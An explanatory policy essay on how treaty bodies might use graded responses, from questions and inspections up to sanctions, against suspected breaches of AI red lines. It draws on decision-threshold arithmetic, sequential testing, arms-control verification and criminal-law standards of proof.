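# Graded responses to suspected breaches of AI red lines

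## The problem of a single threshold, and the proposal for graded responses

An AI red line is a behaviour or use of AI that an agreement or law forbids outright. Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former heads of state have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025. The campaigners behind it give examples such as letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, or building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Governments may suspect that someone has breached such a ban but be unable to prove it. One option is a graded response, in which governments keep a high standard of proof for penalties and let weaker suspicion trigger only steps that take little effort and are easy to undo, such as asking a question or looking more closely.

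Suppose forty states have signed a treaty that bans any AI training run above a set size unless the operator first declares it to an international treaty body. In one member state, State A, satellite pictures show rows of new cooling units on a group of warehouses that nobody has declared as a data centre. Power grid data show the site drawing about 200 megawatts, day and night, for seven weeks. A large training run could produce this evidence, but so could a cryptocurrency mine or a series of smaller, permitted computing jobs. The treaty body's analysts put the chance of a forbidden run at one in three.

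*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes two ways a state can hide such a run, by misusing a declared computing cluster or by using an undeclared one. The warehouses would be an undeclared cluster, so the treaty body has no records from the site to check and must rely on evidence gathered from outside it.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the treaty allows only two responses. The treaty body can make a breach finding, an official decision that State A has crossed the red line, and sanctions follow, or it can do nothing. It needs a decision threshold, the level of confidence at which a finding becomes better than doing nothing, and any threshold will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. If the body condemns State A and the warehouses turn out to hold a cryptocurrency mine, it has treated a compliant party as a violator, which is a false positive. If it does nothing and the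 run is real, it has failed to act against a violator, which is a false negative.

If the analysts' estimate is sound, then out of thirty incidents with exactly this evidence, about ten would be real breaches and twenty would be innocent. A treaty body that declared a breach every time would condemn about twenty compliant states, while one that never did would let about ten forbidden runs go ahead. Because the thirty cases look the same from outside, the body cannot tell them apart without new evidence, however carefully it judges.

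Better detection technology helps, but someone still has to decide how to act on its results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as tools or processes that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. That confidence can fall well short of certainty. Enforcement, meaning the response to a violation, is outside the paper's scope.

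### Why high stakes pull the threshold down

A false accusation seems a minor harm compared with a missed breach that might end in catastrophe. An apology and some compensation can do much to repair a wrongful finding against State A, but nothing can undo the escape of a system that humans can no longer control. On that reasoning, a one-in-three chance of a breach is more than enough to justify a finding, and one in twenty might be enough.

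The reasoning has some merit, but it has a drawback that is easy to overlook when considering a single frightening case. Suppose the treaty body receives a hundred alerts over some years. In sixty of them the evidence is thin and confidence that a breach occurred is 5 percent. In thirty it is one in three, as with the warehouses, and in the last ten it is 90 percent. On average, that makes 22 real breaches (3, 10 and 9) and 78 innocent alerts. How the body responds to these alerts depends on the threshold.

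| Treaty body declares a breach at | States accused | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent confidence or more | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| 30 percent or more | 40 | 21 | 3 |
| 5 percent or more | 100 | 78 | 0 |

Moving from the top row to the middle one catches 10 more violators but also accuses 20 more innocent states. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches the last 3 violators but adds 57 false accusations. The number of false accusations per additional violator caught rises from 2 to 19.

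False accusations harm the wrongly accused, who lose trade and reputation and may leave the treaty. They can also weaken the treaty, because a penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheats fare worse than everybody else. Among the states behind these hundred alerts, a treaty body with the 80 percent threshold penalises 41 percent of the violators and about 1 percent of the compliant. With the 30 percent threshold, it penalises 86 percent and 27 percent. The gap widens from about 40 percentage points to 59, so a moderate cut in the threshold can strengthen deterrence, and a treaty body might reasonably accept the extra false accusations. At a 5 percent threshold, the treaty body accuses every state that has set off an alert, so the gap vanishes and those states gain nothing from being innocent.

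Governments that have seen 78 out of 100 accusations prove false will probably dismiss the next one, even if it is correct. A state that expects suspicion to lead directly to penalties also has good reason to stop sharing its power data.

The argument from catastrophe does establish a need for speed, but a fast response need not accuse anyone of a breach. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado propose that a few kinds of AI incident should go to the international level at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short. Their examples include a developer losing control of a model and somebody copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of the developer's hands. At that stage, they propose that governments coordinate to contain the incident. This response is far lighter than a breach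 finding, and early, uncertain evidence justifies it far more easily.

### A ladder of responses

Under the proposal for graded responses, a treaty would replace the single threshold between silence and condemnation with a response ladder. The ladder lists responses in order of severity and sets the level of confidence required for each. The treaty body could then act before settling whether a state is guilty, as long as it was confident enough to justify the particular response.

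The table below applies a sample ladder to the warehouses. The percentages are invented and show only the order of the steps. One can calculate the right figure for each step from how much harm each kind of error would do.

| Step | Confidence required | Gathers information? | Reversible? | Punishes or coerces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: State A must explain the power use by a deadline | 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
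| Added monitoring: more satellite passes, a meter on the power line | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspection: experts enter the warehouses at short notice | 25% | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Temporary suspension: the operator halts the computing during the inquiry | 60% | No | Mostly | Not in intent |
| Sanction: fines, trade restrictions or loss of treaty rights | 90% | No | Partly | Yes |
| Force: seizing or destroying the site | 99% | No | No | Yes |

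When the chance of a breach is one in three, the treaty body may question, monitor and inspect, but it may not yet halt the computing, let alone punish anyone. If inspectors find mining machines, confidence in a breach drops towards zero and the case closes with little damage done. If they find thousands of AI chips wired together for a single job, confidence may pass 90 percent, and the treaty body can then impose sanctions, backed by evidence that other governments will accept.

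The steps in the top three rows are mainly meant to gather information. Treaties have formal versions of two of them. A clarification request is a demand that a party explain a doubtful matter within a fixed time, and a challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another party or the treaty body has named.

Reversible steps are those whose effects the treaty body can undo with little loss if the suspicion proves wrong, though the distinction is less clear in practice than the table suggests. Asking State A a question does little harm, but it also warns State A that somebody is looking, which is a reason to begin with quiet monitoring in some cases. Inspectors who leave a building still know the trade secrets they saw there. A suspended computing job can start again, but by then an innocent operator has paid for weeks of idle machines.

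Temporary suspension is meant to stop a possible danger from growing while others find out whether it is real. It gives the treaty body little information and is not meant as a penalty. It is an awkward step because it may matter most for a training run that could finish within weeks, but it is also the first step that seriously hurts a party that has done nothing wrong.

### Confidence, gravity and defiance

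People use "graded response" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about enforcement go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

Scaling to confidence means that the response gets stronger as the evidence gets stronger. The suspected act, one forbidden training run at one site, stays the same while the probability that it happened changes.

Scaling to gravity means that worse breaches draw heavier responses, even when nobody doubts the facts. A fine may be enough if State A admits to a run slightly over the limit, but not if the run was a hundred times over. Gomez and Machado's framework has such a scale, with five levels of harm.

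Scaling to defiance means that a party that keeps offending, or keeps ignoring orders, faces a stronger response each time. Here too, nobody is uncertain about what happened. For example, a state that files a declaration late gets a reminder, and after the fourth late filing it loses its vote.

Graded responses to *suspected* breaches scale with confidence that a breach occurred, but gravity and defiance still matter. Gravity affects where the thresholds belong, because the treaty body can justify suspending a computing job on weaker evidence when the feared run is more dangerous. Defiance is more confusing because it can matter for two reasons. If State A turns inspectors away, the treaty body might respond more severely because refusing is itself an offence, or because it makes a hidden training run more likely. But if the warehouses are inside a naval base, State A would want to keep foreigners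 out whether or not it was training anything. Its refusal may then clearly violate the duty to admit inspectors and still be very weak evidence of a hidden training run.

### Where AI red lines stand in December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, states have no such binding global agreement. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

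Binding rules on AI exist on a smaller scale. The European Union bans some uses of AI within its territory. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. That treaty obliges its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no limit on dangerous training runs.

Support for going further is broad but tentative. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It invites UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. No American or Chinese leader signed. At the Security Council that month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according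 to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, nations agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The United States and China have taken one small step that belongs among the mildest graded responses. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. But by mid-November neither government had publicly explained what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

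*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared existing rules with the risks that red-line campaigners most want to cover, and concluded that negotiators drafting an agreement will find few national models for the worst dangers. The campaigners propose a list of prohibitions, a system of verification and an independent body to oversee both, but they do not specify how sure that body must be before it acts. Some researchers have gone into more detail, notably in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a procedure for "ambiguous situations or possible non-compliance".

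### Escape or delay

Whether such a procedure would help with the warehouses depends on what the early steps reveal, and how quickly. If State A opens the doors in the first week, the treaty body soon knows what is inside and can avoid both a false accusation and a missed breach. If State A answers the question politely, disputes the inspectors' mandate and offers a visit next month, the analysts may still put the chance of a breach at one in three when the run finishes. The treaty body must then still choose between accusing on weak evidence and letting the matter go, with less time to decide. It is therefore an open question whether graded responses avoid this choice or only postpone it.

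## When a middle option reduces both kinds of error: a worked model

Doctors often have to decide whether to give a risky treatment to a patient who may not have the disease. They can withhold the treatment, give it, or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to work out which is best from the probability of disease, the reliability and risks of the test, and the benefits and risks of the treatment. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

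The same calculation works for a suspected breach, with a sanction in place of the treatment and an inspection in place of the test. The biggest difference is that a government may try to fool the inspectors. The calculation is still the simplest way to see how much a response ladder can help and when it doesn't help at all.

### Two options

Let p be the probability that State A's warehouses hold a forbidden training run. Suppose that missing a real breach does 100 units of harm and sanctioning an innocent state does 50, while a correct decision does none. Suppose also that a timely sanction stops the run.

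The treaty body's expected loss is 100p if it waits and 50(1-p) if it sanctions. The two are equal when p is 50/(50+100), or one in three, so that is the decision threshold. For the warehouses, p is exactly one in three, so either choice has an expected loss of 33.3.

This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. The sample ladder required 90 percent confidence for sanctions, which the formula gives only if a false sanction is nine times as bad as a missed breach. Few people who worry about losing control of AI would accept that ratio, so a high standard for sanctions needs some other justification.

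People are also bad at guessing what their own thresholds should be. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies of when doctors treat tuberculosis without a firm diagnosis. Most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20 to 50 percent, but calculations based on the harms of treating and not treating put the threshold at about 2 or 3 percent. One likely reason is that doctors consider a death caused by needless treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Officials may be similarly reluctant to accuse a powerful state in public, which is a reason to write down the assumed harms before a crisis.

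### Adding an inspection

Now give the treaty body an inspection that costs 3 units, detects 80 percent of real breaches and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of innocent cases. The body will sanction after an alarm and wait after a clean result. Its expected loss has three parts:

- the inspection itself, which costs 3
- breaches that the inspectors miss, 100 × 0.2 × p, or 20p
- false alarms, 50 × 0.1 × (1-p), or 5 - 5p

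These add up to 8 + 15p. Inspecting beats waiting when 8 + 15p is less than 100p, or when p is above about 9 percent. It beats immediate sanctions when 8 + 15p is less than 50(1-p), or when p is below about 65 percent. For the warehouses, inspecting lowers the expected loss from 33.3 to 13.

The single threshold of 33 percent has become two. The treaty body can now act on much weaker suspicion, because the action is only an inspection. But it needs much stronger suspicion to sanction without inspecting first, because it now has a better alternative. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, describes the same effect in medicine, where a new test "splits" the decision threshold.

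Of the hundred alerts from the previous section, the treaty body under the new rule ignores the sixty at 5 percent, inspects the thirty at one in three, and immediately sanctions the ten at 90 percent.

| Rule | States sanctioned | False positives | False negatives | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction at 80 percent or more | 10 | 1 | 13 | 1,350 |
| Sanction at 30 percent or more | 40 | 21 | 3 | 1,350 |
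| Inspect from 9 to 65 percent, sanction above that | 20 | 3 | 5 | 740 |

The strict rule still produces fewer false positives than inspections do, and the loose rule produces fewer false negatives. But without inspectors, the treaty body could get down to 5 missed breaches only by sanctioning 24 of the 30 middling cases without knowing which states were guilty. Sixteen of those states would be innocent, which would bring the total to 17 false positives, compared with 3 with inspections.

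Deterrence also improves. The treaty body now penalises 77 percent of the violators behind these alerts and 4 percent of the compliant states, a gap of 73 percentage points, compared with 59 under the looser of the two single thresholds.

### The choice that remains

An inspection is useful only if its result could change what the treaty body does. If the chance of a breach is 3 percent, an alarm raises it to about 20 percent, which is too low for a sanction. If the chance is 80 percent, a clean result lowers it to 47 percent, which is still high enough to justify one. Even a free inspection would be worth making only when the chance of a breach is between about 6 and 69 percent, and the cost of 3 narrows that range to 9 to 65 percent.

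At the warehouses, the inspection result does affect the decision. An alarm raises the chance of a breach from 33 to 80 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 10 percent. The treaty body applies the same 33 percent threshold as before, so it sanctions after an alarm and lets the matter go after a clean result. The inspection improves the evidence, but the treaty body must still decide whether to accuse State A, and it will sometimes be wrong. One in five of the states it sanctions after an alarm will be innocent, and one in ten of those it clears will be cheating.

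Suppose the chance of a breach was only 10 percent before the inspection. An alarm raises it to 47 percent, which is above the 33 percent threshold, so the treaty body should sanction a state that is still more likely innocent than guilty. Many governments would refuse to take part, which is one reason to want a higher standard for the last step.

But a higher standard of proof can make a single inspection worse than doing nothing. If the treaty requires 90 percent confidence for a sanction, one alarm at the warehouses is not enough, because it raises confidence to only 80 percent. The inspection can then never lead to a sanction, and its cost raises the expected loss from 33.3 to 36.3. If the treaty body inspects again after the first alarm, and the errors in the two inspections are unrelated, a second alarm raises confidence to 97 percent, which is enough for a sanction.

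Requiring two alarms gives an expected loss of 16.3, compared with 13 for acting on one. Over thirty cases like the warehouses, it lowers the average number of innocent states sanctioned from 2 to 0.2 but raises the average number of missed breaches from 2 to 3.6. A treaty body could reasonably choose either rule, but to use the stricter one it has to be able to collect the extra evidence.

### When to stop gathering evidence

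In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald described a rule for choosing between two actions when evidence can be collected piece by piece. The investigator first decides what risk of each error is tolerable. Those risks fix an upper and a lower bound, and the investigator keeps adding cases until the total evidence reaches one of them.

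The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the results if there was a breach, divided by their probability if there was none. The probability of an alarm is 80 percent if there was a breach and 10 percent if there was none, so each alarm multiplies the ratio by 8. The corresponding probabilities for a clean result are 20 and 90 percent, so each clean result multiplies the ratio by 2/9.

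To hold each kind of error to roughly 5 percent, the treaty body would set the bounds at 19 and 1/19. One alarm gives a ratio of 8, so the inquiry continues. A second alarm raises the ratio to 64, and the body imposes sanctions. Two clean results give 4/81, just below the lower bound, and the body closes the case. One alarm and one clean result give 1.8, close to the starting ratio of 1.

When both error rates are 3 percent or less, a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, needs on average about half as many observations as a test with a fixed number, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*. That figure comes from a standard textbook case, and inspections of data centres would not match it exactly.

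The bounds can also come from the losses and the burden of each inspection. At the warehouses, a treaty body that accepts the 33 percent threshold has little reason to inspect twice. After one alarm, the expected loss is 10 if it sanctions at once and 20 if it inspects again. After one clean result, a second inspection reduces the expected loss from 10 to only 9.5. Less burdensome inspections would justify a longer inquiry.

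Multiplying the ratios makes sense only if each inspection brings independent new evidence. If both teams of inspectors rely on the same faulty network log, the second alarm adds nothing and the chance of a breach remains 80 percent, but a treaty body that multiplies as usual will believe it is 97 percent. Out of a hundred states sanctioned on such double alarms, twenty would be innocent, not the three the treaty body would expect. Similarly, warnings from three governments count as one if all three bought the same satellite pictures.

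*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes a two-stage search for nuclear warheads hidden in orbit. Inspection spacecraft would first irradiate satellites and look for signs of nuclear material. This stage has a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead in a constellation and a false positive rate of one in a thousand. It could still produce up to about ten false alarms, so if there were only one warhead, perhaps one alarm in twelve would be real. A spacecraft would then inspect the suspicious satellites from closer range or with a higher dose. This is better than repeating the first measurement because a different one is less likely to make the same mistakes.

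### Concealment, delay and higher stakes

The 80 percent detection rate used so far is optimistic if State A has had weeks to prepare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, notes that an early system of international nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The associated weapons programmes were all discovered or abandoned before any produced a weapon.

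If concealment cuts detection to 30 percent, the expected loss from inspecting becomes 8 + 65p. Inspection is then the best choice only when the chance of a breach is between about 23 and 37 percent. The warehouses, at 33 percent, are still in that range, but inspecting them hardly helps. A clean result lowers the chance of a breach only to 28 percent, and State A will probably call it an acquittal.

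Delay also makes inspection less useful. Suppose inspectors again detect 80 percent of real breaches, but there is an even chance that the breach becomes irreversible before they report. The training run could finish, for example, and somebody could copy the model elsewhere. Inspection then leads to a timely sanction in only 40 percent of real breaches. The expected loss is 8 + 55p, and the useful range is about 18 to 40 percent.

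| Inspection | Expected loss | Range where it is the best choice | Expected loss at the warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 80 percent, reports in time | 8 + 15p | 9 to 65 percent | 13.0 |
| Detects 30 percent, reports in time | 8 + 65p | 23 to 37 percent | 29.7 |
| Detects 80 percent, too late half the time | 8 + 55p | 18 to 40 percent | 26.3 |
| Detects 30 percent, too late half the time | 8 + 80p | None | 34.7 |

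If the chance of being too late rises above about 76 percent, the range disappears even for the inspection that detects 80 percent of breaches. The treaty body must then choose between waiting and sanctioning on the evidence it already has. Concealment and delay together can also eliminate the range when neither would alone (bottom row of the table).

A temporary suspension can reduce the danger of waiting for an inspection. Suppose State A obeys an order to halt the computing during the inspection, and the halt removes that danger. If the halt does 6 units of harm to an innocent operator, the expected loss at the warehouses falls from 26.3 to 17. The halt is worth ordering there as long as it does less than 20 units of harm to an innocent operator, which is 40 percent of the harm from a false sanction. The sample ladder's requirement of 60 percent confidence for a suspension would therefore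 be much too strict for a danger this urgent. However, a state that is secretly racing to finish a forbidden run may not obey.

Suppose a missed breach does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, and the inspectors again report in time. If they detect 80 percent of breaches, inspection is now the best choice only when the probability of a breach is between about 1 and 17 percent. At the warehouses the treaty body should sanction immediately, because the one breach in five that inspectors miss would do too much harm. The arithmetic therefore supports the argument from catastrophe if the available inspection is mediocre. But if inspection detects 99 percent of breaches, it remains the best choice up to a probability of about 76 percent. People who think a breach could be catastrophic therefore have a particular reason to pay for very sensitive inspections.

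Good inspections also change how often states cheat. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* points out that better verification makes a state less likely to risk a violation, so an inspector should be more sceptical of apparent evidence of one. Suppose the threat of inspection deters so many violators that the chance of a breach in a case like the warehouses is 10 percent instead of one in three. An alarm that used to mean an 80 percent chance of a breach would then mean a 47 percent chance, so each accusation would be harder to defend even though the agreement was working better.

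The calculation makes inspection look less useful than it is because it treats the result as a plain yes or no. Inspectors would return with chip counts, cabling plans and power records, so a treaty body could require stronger evidence before treating the findings as an alarm when it had little reason to suspect the state. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that models with fixed test accuracy make the testing range too narrow when the real test gives graded results. The same reasoning suggests that the range of 9 to 65 percent is a little too narrow for an inspection of that quality.

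### When refusal is evidence

State A may also refuse to let the inspectors in. The more often innocent states would refuse too, the less its refusal suggests a breach.

The treaty body can calculate how a refusal changes the probability of a breach using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It multiplies the odds of a breach before the refusal by the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that a violator would refuse divided by the chance that an innocent state would. For the warehouses, the odds start at 1 to 2. The refusal rates below are invented.

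| Site and type of inspection | Violators who refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Chance of a breach after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business park, full inspection | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Naval base, full inspection | 90% | 75% | 38% |
| Naval base, inspection designed to protect secrets | 90% | 20% | 69% |

Refusing an inspection is as incriminating as failing one at the business park, but at the naval base it raises the estimate only from 33 to 38 percent. Because the estimate for the warehouses started exactly at the threshold, a treaty body with only two options would have to sanction State A over that small increase. A body with graded responses can look for evidence that doesn't require entry, such as readings from a meter on the power line outside the fence.

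Innocent states often have good reasons to refuse inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security, and that the difficulty of doing both has prevented many agreements. AI inspections have the same problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that one computing cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking a training run might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

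*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that an innocent state may refuse inspection even when inspectors never make mistakes and access imposes almost no burden, so refusal does not always indicate guilt. In the paper's game, a small power may or may not have secret weapons, and a big power must decide whether to attack it. An unarmed small power refuses inspection because proof of weakness could invite an attack. An armed one may also refuse, because revealing its weapons could make it look like the kind of regime that would share them with terrorists. In one equilibrium, the small power never reveals anything, so the big power learns nothing from its refusal. Governments later learned that they had misread Iraq's obstruction in a similar way.

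A state that is behind in AI might likewise want its rivals to stay unsure how far behind it is. No inspection can remove that motive, because the result that would clear the state is what it wants to hide. But if a state is worried only about secrets unrelated to the red line, the treaty body can offer an inspection that measures power and network traffic without examining the programs. Many innocent states then lose their reason to refuse and accept the inspection, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a breach. In the table, the chance that a refusing state has committed a breach rises from 38 to 69 percent.

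### What a ladder needs

The early steps have to be informative. With the original cost and false-alarm rate, inspecting the warehouses is worthwhile only if it leads to a timely sanction in at least 19 percent of real breaches. That threshold is low, but a polite exchange of letters with a determined cheat may not meet it. A treaty should therefore set numerical targets for its inspections. Nuclear safeguards have had such targets for decades. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that in 1977 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, proposed figures for detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not as requirements.

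The early steps also have to impose little total burden, counting both harm to innocent states and inspectors' wages. At the warehouses, the 80 percent inspection is worth up to about 23 units. If leaked secrets raise its burden from 3 to 15 units, its useful range shrinks from 9–65 percent to about 24–46 percent. A later section discusses the burden that AI inspections would impose in practice.

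The early steps must finish while there is still time to act on them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form into finished metal parts for a bomb, and 3 to 12 months to do so with low-enriched uranium. The agency bases the frequency of its inspections on the time available for detection. An AI treaty could similarly base its deadlines on how long a forbidden run would take. Daley points out that a treaty body gets no warning if it detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

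The time available may also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries in which both stop advancing their AI but computing power keeps doubling every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism is plausible. A ten-month inquiry would be fast enough when the treaty begins but too slow a year later, even if everyone follows the procedure. Such a treaty would need to shorten its deadlines over time.

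Finally, the last step must be one that governments will actually use. If the treaty body inspects State A but never sanctions anyone, its expected loss is 3 + 100p, which is the loss from doing nothing plus 3 for the inspection. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a cheat only if the cheat fears consequences that outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's 1961 warning about a violator who expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé doubted that merely returning to the situation before the agreement would deter anyone, because a cheat who was caught might be no worse off than without an agreement.

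Gan's model gives a reason to be less pessimistic. In this model, the only response to cheating is to restart the race, but both countries prefer the pause to the race, so a country caught cheating ends up worse off than if it had kept to the pause. A country gets 2.5 units from the pause, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from the race, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive.

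The threat works only if the betrayed country would carry it out. In the same example, that country gets 1.0 from restarting the race and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. But if it valued strategic control half as much, restarting would be worth only 0.4, and it would do better to wait. A rival who knew this could cheat without fearing the response.

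## Partial proof and partial punishment in criminal law

Police officers and judges have had to act on uncertain evidence for much longer than treaty bodies have. Under American law, the police may do more to a suspect as the evidence gets stronger, but no court may punish anyone until prosecutors have proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Many courts in early modern Europe graded the punishment as well, and gave a lighter sentence when the proof was incomplete. A response ladder for AI red lines could grade only the investigation, as American law does, or grade the penalties too.

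### Stops, arrests and convictions

In 1963 a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and peering in. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothes and found guns. He had no warrant and too little evidence for an arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), and American police may now make brief stops and limited searches on "reasonable suspicion".

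To arrest someone, the police need "probable cause". This standard does not require even a preponderance of the evidence, which would mean that guilt is more likely than not (Roberts 2018). The police can therefore lawfully arrest someone who is probably innocent. About a third of American arrests end in dismissal or acquittal.

A conviction needs far more proof. In *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court reversed a judge who had found a juvenile guilty on a preponderance of the evidence and conceded that requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt might have changed the verdict. Fisher (2012), in *Conviction Without Conviction*, cites a survey in which most judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 90 percent, which is also the sample ladder's figure for sanctions.

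The low standard for a stop is tolerable because the stop is short and any further action depends on what the officer finds. If the detective had felt no guns, he would have had little reason to hold the men. Justice William O. Douglas still dissented, and EBSCO's *Terry v. Ohio* notes his concern about intrusive policing. An accusation can also harm someone after the case ends. Webb (2015) writes in *The Immortal Accusation* that American prosecutors, judges and prison officials regularly hold dismissed charges and even acquittals against people in later decisions. A treaty body that kept questioning the same few states on weak evidence could likewise give them a reputation for cheating that none of its inquiries supported.

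### Punishment for suspicion

From the Middle Ages, courts that followed Roman and canon law required "full proof" of a serious crime, which meant two credible witnesses or a confession. One witness amounted to "half proof". Circumstantial evidence alone, however strong, could not support an ordinary conviction, but enough of it allowed the judge to order torture in the hope of a confession.

The old law therefore required less proof for an investigative step that was worse than many punishments. An authority can do terrible harm even when it is trying to learn something.

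In the early modern period, judges made growing use of "extraordinary punishment", a sentence lighter than the ordinary one, which for serious crimes was often death. They could impose it on suspects who had withstood torture without confessing, or when circumstantial evidence persuaded the court but fell short of the half proof required for torture. German lawyers called this *Verdachtsstrafe*, or punishment for suspicion.

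The legal historian John Langbein argued that imposing lesser punishments on partial proof helped to make torture unnecessary while it was still legal. Forced labour, transportation and imprisonment gave judges serious penalties short of death, which they could impose on convincing evidence without a confession.

A judge might be quite sure of a suspect's guilt but lack full proof because he had only one witness. The lighter sentence then let him get around a rigid rule of evidence. In other cases he was unsure, and the suspect became what the philosopher Michel Foucault called "semi-guilty". A treaty body could face either situation. If a treaty accepted only physical evidence from inside a site, its members might be certain of a breach but unable to declare one, and they would then need a better rule of evidence rather than a milder penalty.

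### The case for graded sentences

Modern courts are supposed to ignore any remaining doubt about guilt when they set sentences. Lando (2004) argues in *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence* that this wastes punishment.

Suppose courts convict 210 people of the same crime. In 110 cases the main evidence is witness testimony, and guilt is 90 percent likely. In the other 100 it is DNA evidence, and guilt is 99 percent likely. Each group contains 99 guilty people.

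| Evidence | Guilty | Innocent | Uniform sentence | Graded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness (90 percent) | 99 | 11 | 3 years | 2 years |
| DNA (99 percent) | 99 | 1 | 3 years | 4 years |

The guilty serve three years on average under both schemes, so both should deter equally if would-be offenders care only about the average sentence. But innocent people serve 26 years in total under the graded scheme, compared with 36 under the uniform one, so the graded scheme requires ten fewer years of imprisonment overall.

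Lando's general proof works in the same way. As long as a smaller share of defendants are innocent when the evidence is stronger, a court can punish the innocent less, without changing the threat to the guilty, by moving a little punishment from weaker cases to stronger ones.

Some jurors already seem to reason like this. Fisher cites interviews with Florida jurors who had chosen a life sentence over the death penalty. Of these, 69 percent said lingering doubt about guilt was their reason, although Florida law did not recognise such doubt as grounds for leniency.

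Lando's argument is about how to treat people whom a court would convict anyway. He does not propose punishing people on weak suspicion. He expects courts should still acquit below some threshold, if only because a trial costs too much to be worth holding for a tiny sentence.

It also assumes that wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence. For murder this is reasonable, because if a person decides not to kill, there is no murder for which they could be wrongly convicted. Speeding is different, as Lando notes, because the police can accuse a driver of an offence that nobody committed. The suspected training run at State A's warehouses is more like speeding. If compliant states can expect accusations too, they gain less from complying. This is a further reason to penalise states more lightly when the evidence is weaker, but also a reason not to start penalising states that the treaty body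 would otherwise have left alone.

### Punishing below reasonable doubt

Fisher would extend graded punishment to people whom courts now acquit. For a crime that carries a life sentence, proof by a preponderance of the evidence might bring only a fine. "Clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard, might bring a prison term shorter than life.

Fisher recognises that Lando's argument alone supports the opposite conclusion. If a year in prison deters most when the court is surest of guilt, the state should use all its prison years on the surest cases. Fisher therefore adds two more considerations.

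First, offenders seem to mind the early years of a sentence most. Research that Fisher cites suggests they see a five-year term as only two to four times as severe as a one-year term. Suppose they see it as three times as severe. A 10 percent chance of five years and a 50 percent chance of one year both come to half a year on average, but the 50 percent threat is about 1.7 times as strong. Second, the last pieces of evidence are often the hardest to get, so a very high standard of proof lets many guilty people go free, and would-be offenders can take that into account.

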